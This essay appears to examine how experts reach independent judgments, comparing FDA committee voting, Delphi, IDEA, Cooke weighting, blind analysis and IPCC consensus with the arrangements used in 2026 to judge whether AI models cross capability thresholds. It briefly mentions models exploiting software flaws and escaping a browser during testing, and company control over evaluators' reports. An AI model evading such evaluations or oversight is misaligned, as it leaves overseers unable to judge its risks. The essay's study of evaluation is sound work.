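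Reading the proof at one line a second without stopping would take 197 days. Nobody had to do this, because Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier steps or from stated axioms. The experts only had to check that the final statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof used no extra assumptions, and that the checking program worked properly.

Checking a proof without such a program can take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly by computer, that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. A team of referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales and his colleagues removed the doubt in 2014 with a computer-checked version.

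On 25 November a second version of the Riemann proof appeared, with only 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone who runs such checks gets nearly all the evidence directly and with little effort, so even the tenth person to do so is judging the evidence rather than repeating the opinion of the first nine. A famous mathematician who disliked the result could not have delayed its acceptance for long.

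The checks established that the theorem is true, but they could not show how much of the work Claude had done. Anyone judging a threshold for automated research would want to know where the human guidance ended, and the 17 million lines of Lean do not contain that information. Outsiders depend on Alpöge's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

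### Weaknesses that nobody could publish

In December experts quickly agreed about a discovery that almost none of them could examine. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies had told the US government before the announcement. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

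The United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat.

Two rival companies separately reaching similar conclusions is better evidence than one company's word. But the companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether both found the same weakness. The British agency learned of the discovery through the Americans, but its confirmation still carries weight because a competent cryptographer who sees a mathematical weakness can work out whether it is real without trusting whoever discovered it. In 2002, by contrast, an analyst who saw every report on Iraq's mobile laboratories would still have had to decide whether to believe the defector behind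 them.

The companies and governments also acted as if they believed the weaknesses were serious. Both companies brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. Bloomingbit reported that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply, although the Financial Times had found that the discoveries did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Traders knew no more about the mathematics than other outsiders, so the fall added no evidence about how serious the weaknesses were.

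### What the quick cases had in common

| | Independent discovery | Ease of checking | Outside access | Visible consequences | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 matched its early version within weeks | Hard, with many flaws secret and two abilities confused | AISI and about 50 organisations | A surge in recorded flaws | One to nine weeks on exploiting flaws; none by June on finding them |
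| GPT-6 Astra | Earlier models had made similar but smaller advances | Easy for one attack, hard for "many" systems | Irregular and other selected testers | New flaws, which testers reported to maintainers | 25 days inside OpenAI; no outside verdict from Irregular or AISI |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Two companies, separately | Easy for specialists who see the mathematics | Governments | Faster moves to newer standards | Within days of the announcement |
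| Riemann hypothesis | One discovery | Very easy by computer | Anyone | None needed | One day |

Independent discovery helped with cryptography, but mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without it. Open access cannot have been essential either, since officials confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses in secret. In both cryptography and mathematics, where agreement came quickly, a qualified person who had the material could settle the question alone. The speed can be explained without the triggers described in theories of silence, such as a respected defector or a safer way to speak up.

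Dramatic events did less to settle disputes than one might expect. The year's most alarming event, the break-in at Hugging Face, led OpenAI to pause some training and tighten its controls. But OpenAI says that Astra, the model it judged a few weeks later, was not involved, so the break-in was not direct evidence about that model.

Some parts of a threshold decision could be as quick to check as the Riemann proof. When Astra attacked the browser, it either got out or did not, and another laboratory with the same model and software could repeat the attempt. Experts will still disagree about how to interpret the threshold's wording. The Lean community did not have this problem, because mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before November.

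## Committee procedures tested in other fields

Anyone with a copy of Lean could check the Riemann proof, but most threshold questions need a group's judgment. Drug regulators, ecologists, physicists and intelligence agencies have all tried procedures to stop members of such groups from repeating one another. Researchers have checked several of these procedures against what happened later.

### Voting in turn and voting at once

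The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult applications for new drugs and medical devices. A meeting usually lasts a day. Members question the manufacturer and the agency's scientists, discuss the data, and vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. The FDA does not have to follow the advice but usually does.

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in seating order, each explaining their vote before the next person spoke. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) cites Banerjee's herding model as one reason for the change. It also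 tells chairs to clarify a question before the vote, because members who explained their votes in turn could change the question's meaning. It rules out secret ballots so that the public can see which expert holds which opinion.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how much members had copied each other. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting. The later questions may have been harder, so this difference alone doesn't prove copying. They therefore built a model in which some members rely only on their own assessment and others also take account of the votes they have heard. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how often members agree when they can't copy, and the order of yeses and noes in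 the sequential votes to estimate how much hearing earlier votes increased agreement.

Newham and Midjord estimated that around half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, which the member would have cast differently without hearing the others. That share is much lower because earlier votes often supported a member's own view or were too evenly split to outweigh it. Even so, herding made committees look far more united, raising the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25% in one simulation. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% against 38%).

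The 9% estimate comes from a model that assumes everyone wants only to vote correctly. The model can't distinguish whether a member followed her colleagues because she learned something from their votes or because she didn't want to be the only dissenter.

### Whether the discussion or the vote improved

Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied the transcripts of 563 of these meetings, held between 1999 and 2016. They too found that unanimity fell, from 45% of votes to 26%, or to 32% after they adjusted for differences between the meetings. But they think the FDA was mostly right for the wrong reason. A member who expects to hear everyone's vote and reasons before her own turn can sit quietly through the discussion. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out beforehand what her colleagues know.

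The transcripts fit this account. After the change, members addressed more of their questions to one another and shared the speaking time more equally. Chan and Markou also measured how varied each discussion was, using software that places words with similar meanings close together and calculates how widely a meeting's words are spread. Discussions became more varied after 2007, and more varied discussions ended in a unanimous vote less often. They estimate that the increase in variety accounts for about 52% of the fall in unanimity. Their estimate for the rest, which would include any effect of independent voting, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

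That is weaker support for their claim than it sounds. On their scale, the estimated effect of discussion was 0.27, only slightly larger than the remainder of 0.25. A drug with more complicated risks could also produce both a wider discussion and a split vote, without one causing the other. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) provides separate support for the value of discussion. Its model of later FDA meetings implies that cutting the time for questions and discussion would generally make recommendations much less accurate.

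Chan and Markou then followed the new drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the strongest safety warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning added | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
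| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 72% of new drugs after the change and 67% before it, so they had not simply become stricter. But there had been less time for problems to appear with the later drugs. When Chan and Markou adjusted for that, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant.

Every committee switched at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The FDA also tightened its rules on members' financial ties to drug companies, and it had faced years of criticism over Vioxx. The table shows that 53% of the drugs approved after the change carried a boxed warning from the start (77 of 145), compared with 39% before it (27 of 70). Better committees might have spotted those risks earlier, but another explanation is that the criticism may have made the FDA quicker to require warnings. The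 results on voting and discussion still held when Chan and Markou looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair.

Simultaneous voting doesn't stop early speakers from influencing the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of one FDA panel on heart devices where at least one member dissented. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more often in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. Early speakers may have won over enough colleagues to put themselves in the majority. The study covered a single panel, though, and the result for simultaneous votes was only just statistically significant (P = 0.045).

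A voting rule helps only if the agency asks for a vote. The FDA consulted its advisory committees less often over the 2010s, and when it overruled them it tended to favour approval, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the agency decided in September 2025 to stop using the committees for individual drugs. It still convened one for two cancer drugs in April 2026.

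### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without the pressure of a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, an organiser circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone answers again. In an early trial, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360.

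Nobody could check those answers, so the range might have narrowed because people reasoned better or because they merely drifted towards the middle, as in the Zurich experiment. Where researchers could check, Delphi has done fairly well. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted 12 studies in which it beat a simple average of separate judgments, two in which it did worse and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Anonymity protects a junior member from pressure to defer to a famous one, but a summary that shows only the average encourages people to move towards it without giving them any evidence that they should.

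The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version that does not aim for agreement. Each expert first studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. A facilitator shows the group all the answers under code names and asks people at both extremes to explain their reasoning. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

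*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on predictions about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of coral-eating starfish that divers would count on a two-minute tow. Seventy-six people in eight groups answered the first round, and 58 answered the second. One participant first guessed 60 starfish. During the discussion he realised he had misread the question and changed his answer to 0.6, which was much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

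Most of the improvement came from averaging. On the study's error scale, the median person scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group scored 0.032. After the discussion, the groups' score fell to 0.027. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The share of the groups' ranges that contained the true value rose from 69% to 77%, against a target of 80%. There was no sign that people rushed towards the average, since they typically changed only three of their best estimates.

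The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come simply from asking people to reconsider their answers. Its other findings are more useful for choosing a panel. Years of experience, job title and self-rated expertise did not predict who would be accurate, and groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people together. Participants asked to name experts listed 85 men and 37 women, although the men in the study were on average more overconfident than the women.

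The protocol works well against misread questions, people who dominate the discussion and unstated reasons, but it can't add knowledge that the group lacks. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials in rare diseases, warns that the experts' beliefs may be inaccurate and recommends checking them against the trial data later.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

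If credentials don't identify the best judges, an organiser can test the experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed a method in which experts answer the real questions along with test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the organization's use of this method to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food.

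For every question, each expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. If an expert judged her own uncertainty perfectly, 5% of the true answers would fall below her range, 45% between its lower end and her middle value, 45% between her middle value and its upper end, and 5% above the range. An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfect judge would, by chance, stray at least as far from those proportions as she did. A separate informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, and her weight is the product of the two scores.

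Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions. A perfect judge would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four bands.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Accuracy | Informativeness | Accuracy × informativeness | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 51% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 49% |
| Carl | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.01 | under 1% |

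Carl sounds the most precise, but 8 of the 20 answers fell outside his ranges when only two should have. Ben's narrower ranges nearly make up for his slightly worse accuracy, but Carl's accuracy is too poor for narrow ranges to offset. If the three then put the chance of some event at 10%, 20% and 60%, a simple average gives 30%, while Cooke's weights give about 15%.

Cooke's method might favour people who happened to do well on the test. To check this, researchers set the weights using some of the test questions and score the result on the rest. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* cites one such check, covering 62 studies, as evidence for Cooke's performance weights. In a later check, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies. Their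 advantage came from giving ranges about half as wide as those from equal weights, which did better on accuracy alone. Someone who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme result might therefore prefer equal weights.

The weights also depend on the test questions, which have to come from parts of a field where answers exist. The experts who know those parts best may be no better than their colleagues at judging something new. A panel of a dozen can also end up relying almost entirely on two or three people, and if those few have read the same flawed study, that study can largely determine the panel's result.

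### Hiding the answer from the people who measure it

Blind analysis guards against the kind of clustering seen in the speed-of-light measurements. The experimenters hide a number that the final result depends on, and reveal it only after they have made all their corrections and committed to publishing whatever comes out. In the early 1930s the American physicist Frank Dunnington needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate a property of the electron. He asked his machinist to cut it at roughly 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact figure, and he measured it only after he had finished everything else.

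Large experiments now do much the same. A team at Fermilab in Illinois measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon, using a clock whose exact rate only two outsiders knew. When the team learned the rate in 2021, its result closely matched one from Brookhaven National Laboratory some 20 years earlier. Nobody could have adjusted the result to match, so the agreement is better evidence than Birge's eight matching values for the speed of light.

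The best measurements of the effect of blinding come from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) analysed 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the benefit by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio.

Blind analysis doesn't correct errors caused by faulty equipment. The Fermilab team had reused Brookhaven's magnet, so an undiscovered flaw in it could have affected both results. In 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos had arrived from Switzerland about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Its physicists had analysed the data blind, using deliberately outdated timing values until the end. The error was later traced mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable.

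### A secret test signal

On 16 September 2010, the gravitational-wave detectors of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations recorded what looked like two massive objects spiralling together. Nobody had detected a gravitational wave directly before. Software flagged the signal within minutes, and the collaborations alerted astronomers to point telescopes at that part of the sky. Analysts spent six months studying the signal and calculated that chance noise would produce one that strong less than once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery.

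In March 2011, hundreds of members met to hear whether the signal was real, and learned that a few authorised colleagues had faked it by moving the detectors' mirrors. Everyone had known that such a test might happen during that run of observations, but not whether or when it would.

The test checked parts of the process that ordinary calibration leaves out, including whether a large group of cautious people could agree to claim a discovery. A similar test in 2007 had gone less well, because analysts noticed the false signal but did not think it strong enough to claim. The practice helps prevent both false claims and missed discoveries, because analysts who know that a signal may be a planted test have reason to look for faults in it but also not to dismiss it. When a real wave arrived in September 2015, the collaborations' members first had to make sure that no one had planted it.

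One planted signal is a small sample, and its designers can only imitate what they can already imagine. Six months is also a long time for hundreds of scientists to spend on a drill.

### What a search for agreement leaves out

Procedures that keep members' judgments independent leave a group with a range of opinions. If the group must publish a single statement, it may omit whatever its members can't agree on. The best-studied case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose authors review climate research and whose member governments approve each summary line by line.

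In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 its main table gave 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That table left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, where glaciers had recently sped up in ways that computer models could not reproduce. The report's text acknowledged the omission, added that faster flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimetres, and did not rule out more. Readers who looked only at the table would have seen the top of the range fall without learning what it excluded.

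O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, interviewed the people involved about West Antarctica. New observations had reasonably made the authors less certain, but the panel had also changed how it selected authors and divided them into writing groups, which made it harder for them to agree on a range. The panel omitted a number for West Antarctica because experts had become more worried and more divided, and the omission made the number in the table lower.

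In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) proposed that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a mild one because they value restraint and fear looking emotional or partisan. Sea-level measurements fit this explanation. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) calculated that the sea had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year since the early 1990s, while the IPCC's central projection for the period was 2.0. But temperatures had risen about as much as the IPCC projected, and its 2007 assessment overstated one danger by claiming that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. A few well-known underestimates can't establish how common the bias is.

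The panel later found a way to publish both the range most of its authors accepted and the disputed higher rise that worried some of them. In 2013 Bamber and Aspinall used Cooke's method to survey ice specialists, whose weighted estimate was that ice sheets would add 29 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely total rise of 63 to 101 centimetres under very high emissions. Drawing partly on a newer survey of this kind, it added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out.

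### Putting disagreement on the record

American intelligence agencies that disagree with a joint estimate have long been able to have their dissent printed in it, traditionally as a footnote. This lets the majority state a clear view without bargaining over every word, and gives the minority less reason to hold out for vague language.

Recorded dissents also let people check later who was right. Around 1960 the agencies disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. In footnotes to the joint estimate, the Air Force, which wanted more American missiles, said the figures were too low, while the Army and Navy said they were too high. Satellite photographs soon showed that the lowest figures had been the closest. If the agencies had settled on a compromise, nobody could have learned whose judgment to trust next time. But a reader in 1960 could not have told which footnote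 to believe, and each service's view favored its own budget.

The device also depends on someone being ready to dissent. In September 1962, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected otherwise and sent cables saying so from his honeymoon in France, but the agencies issued the estimate without his view. American aircraft photographed the missiles less than a month later.

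Even a printed dissent can lose force if readers are not told who dissented. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate attributed the doubts about the aluminium tubes to "some" specialists, so readers could not tell that these included the Energy Department's uranium enrichment experts.

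## Arrangements for judging AI thresholds independently

An outside expert judging an AI model can lose her independence if the company shows her only part of the evidence, if she hears someone else's verdict before writing down her own, or if someone can stop her from publishing. The arrangements in use in late 2026 differ in which of these problems they prevent, and none prevents all of them.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Do people record judgments before sharing them? | Who can block publication |
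|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | A few METR staff see much of the company's private evidence | Usually not, since most reviews start from the company's own report | The company, by veto in earlier agreements and by redaction in the newest |
| Government testing | Official testers, for models that companies share | No known rule | Unclear to outsiders |
| International expert reports | Authors, who rely mostly on published work | No, because authors draft together | The authors have the final say over the International AI Safety Report |
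| Surveys and Delphi studies | Respondents, who rely mostly on published work | Yes | The researchers |
| Staff with legal protection | Employees, within their own work | Not unless they file a report | Employers, though some laws forbid punishing staff for certain disclosures |

### The terms of METR's reviews

METR began its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on 6 March, when the company gave a small METR team a private supplement. According to METR, the supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether research was speeding up, and the questions from the staff survey. METR had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive passages from METR's review, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made. During this pilot, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It used neither power, and METR wants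 future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

A company's power to veto reviews can distort what readers learn even from the reviews it allows. If half of all reviews are critical and companies block half of those, two-thirds of the published reviews will be favourable. A reviewer may also soften her wording to avoid a veto. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so readers would have noticed if no review had appeared.

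METR had read Anthropic's conclusion before it formed its own, and it showed the company its objections and a draft before publication. Both steps could have made its judgment less independent. To reduce this problem, METR (2026) published its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see which objections METR dropped and why.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that had different terms. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could have left silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. A veto over a review that everyone expects may do less harm in this respect than a silent exit.

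METR also said that because it depends on good relations with the companies, it objected to few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

For its September summary on Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it (METR, 2026).

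### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The old terms still applied to work agreed earlier. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic still had a veto, which it again did not use.

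The larger study that METR published in November took eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR could freely publish its main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still had to take most of the conclusion on trust.

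*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much private evidence can matter. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace, the level set in its threshold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was "plausible". Someone who had read only the public statement would have thought the company was further from its threshold than someone who had read both.

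Confidentiality also limits checking inside METR. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This prevents leaks, but it also prevents most of METR's experts from catching a colleague's mistake.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see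 or how they should report it. Anthropic also thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping clients use AI, so it has a reason beyond Anthropic's payments not to offend a leading AI supplier.

### Government testers and shared tests

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own tests instead of reviewing a company's. They do not depend on fees from AI companies, and they can consult officials who know secret details about weapons. But they have relied largely on companies to give them access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US center in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Outsiders do not know the full terms of such agreements, so they can't tell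 how much influence a company has over what is published. A government may also have its own reasons to withhold a result.

Testing a model is also different from deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. The British institute published tests of both Mythos Preview and Astra without saying whether either model had crossed one. A company that disagreed with an official test result could still decide for itself.

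The two governments' findings are not fully separate either. In late 2024 the institutes tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together and published the results jointly. Many evaluators, including official ones, run their tests on Inspect, free software written by the British institute. METR works with that institute, belongs to a consortium set up by the American one, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

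People also move between these organisations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, later led safety work at the American institute. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SecureBio, which helped create the virology test that the major developers share, is now one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. These people have rare skills and the field would be hard to staff without them, but they may have learned to trust the same methods.

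Shared methods can make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of real crossings. If their errors are independent, both miss a crossing 4% of the time. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a flaw in a test they share, both miss it about 11% of the time. Even with eight more evaluators who use that test, all ten would miss it about 10% of the time.

Laboratories can catch a flaw in a common test only if at least one of them uses a different test. A common test still helps evaluators compare models and catch mistakes in how one laboratory ran it.

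### Three expert bodies

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is the best-established attempt to gather expert opinion on AI risk. For the first edition, published in January 2025, Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The second edition appeared in February 2026. Because AI changes quickly, the authors also began publishing shorter updates between editions in late 2025.

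It mainly assesses existing research. It does not inspect unreleased models or decide whether a particular one has crossed a threshold. It could usefully report how strong the public evidence for a crossing is, but without the private evidence on which many determinations depend.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, despite US opposition. The panel is to summarize the evidence each year without prescribing policy. It cannot require companies to share their test results, and US opposition makes voluntary access harder because most leading AI companies are American.

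Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. Some of Microsoft's rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue depended on the panel's decision. The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what evidence its members would see.

That arrangement gave each company a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's evidence, because OpenAI stood to gain if the panel said yes and Microsoft if it said no. This was an advantage over capability thresholds, where usually only the developer has both the evidence and a large financial interest in the result. In April 2026 the two companies revised the agreement so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. The change removed most of the panel's commercial purpose before the panel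 had made any public judgment.

### Large panels and a conference

A large panel can still lack the evidence that a threshold decision needs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Five still did with practical safeguards.

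These figures are difficult to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would occur 85% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they mostly described the same few disasters, the chance could be little more than 10%. The study also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The results may help officials choose which dangers to study, but the experts forecast harm across the whole industry and did not examine any one model's abilities.

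Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes an even larger group, the leading AI research conference NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He argues that many people produce evidence about AI and some summarise it, but nobody has a proper process for working out what scientists agree on. He recommends pilots based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors discuss a question until they reach reasoned agreement. They also describe uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent.

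Recording dissent would help, but unless members give their judgments privately before discussing a question, the group cannot tell how much the discussion changed their minds. The climate panel's treatment of West Antarctic ice also shows that authors may leave out a danger because they disagree about its size. The panel's slow pace is also a problem, as it has produced six full assessments in 37 years.

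Parallel efforts to form a consensus would be useful for threshold decisions, though Bommasani worries that they would fragment the field. If two groups work separately and reach the same conclusion, readers learn more than if one large group reaches it. Bommasani also acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI industry money and that company staff help lead it. He thinks rules like those the conference uses for reviewing papers could manage these conflicts of interest.

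### What 166 experts wanted

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. They answered anonymously on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
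| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check for crossings | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| State bodies should check for crossings | 0.89 |
| AI companies should check for crossings | 0.79 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were more willing to let companies check whether thresholds had been crossed than to let them set the thresholds alone. They also preferred accredited checkers to a mix of accredited and unaccredited ones, which scored only 0.46. Accreditation requires agreed standards, and Anthropic reported two years later that there were none for embedded evaluators.

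The experts disagreed most about whether to base some thresholds on the amount of computing power used in training. The second-largest disagreement was over whether crossing a capability threshold should determine if development pauses. That idea averaged only 0.50, but support rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

People who worked for private businesses were less inclined than other respondents to agree that a company should tell an independent public body when its AI system crosses a threshold (an average of 0.50 against 1.33). They were also less inclined to agree that the limits of current tests make thresholds hard to judge (0.67 against 1.46). These averages are rough because the private-sector group made up only about a fifth of the sample.

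Schuett and colleagues caution that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. They also asked their questions before companies made the disputed determinations of 2025 and 2026, so someone who trusted companies in 2024 to check their own models may have changed her mind since.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A company can limit the influence of its later interests by deciding what counts as crossing a threshold before it sees a model's results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace thresholds described in words with numerical ones tied to risk, and to restore its earlier commitments to pause. The surveyed experts were less enthusiastic about numerical thresholds. The statement that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative averaged 0.62, and almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed.

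The main objection is that tests go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A company bound to a pass mark from 2024 might have to treat every new model as dangerous because they all score near the top of the test. It might also miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

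The experts wanted thresholds to be "future-proof", giving this an average rating of 1.47. Schuett and colleagues took this to mean that thresholds should be updated often, although they admit that respondents could have read it the opposite way. If a threshold's owner can update it often, it provides little protection against changes made for the owner's convenience.

One compromise is to let companies change a trigger but require them to report results under both the old and new versions. When Anthropic lowered the warning mark in its virus-protocol trial, for example, reporting both results would have shown clearly that Mythos Preview's score counted as a warning under the old mark but not the new one.

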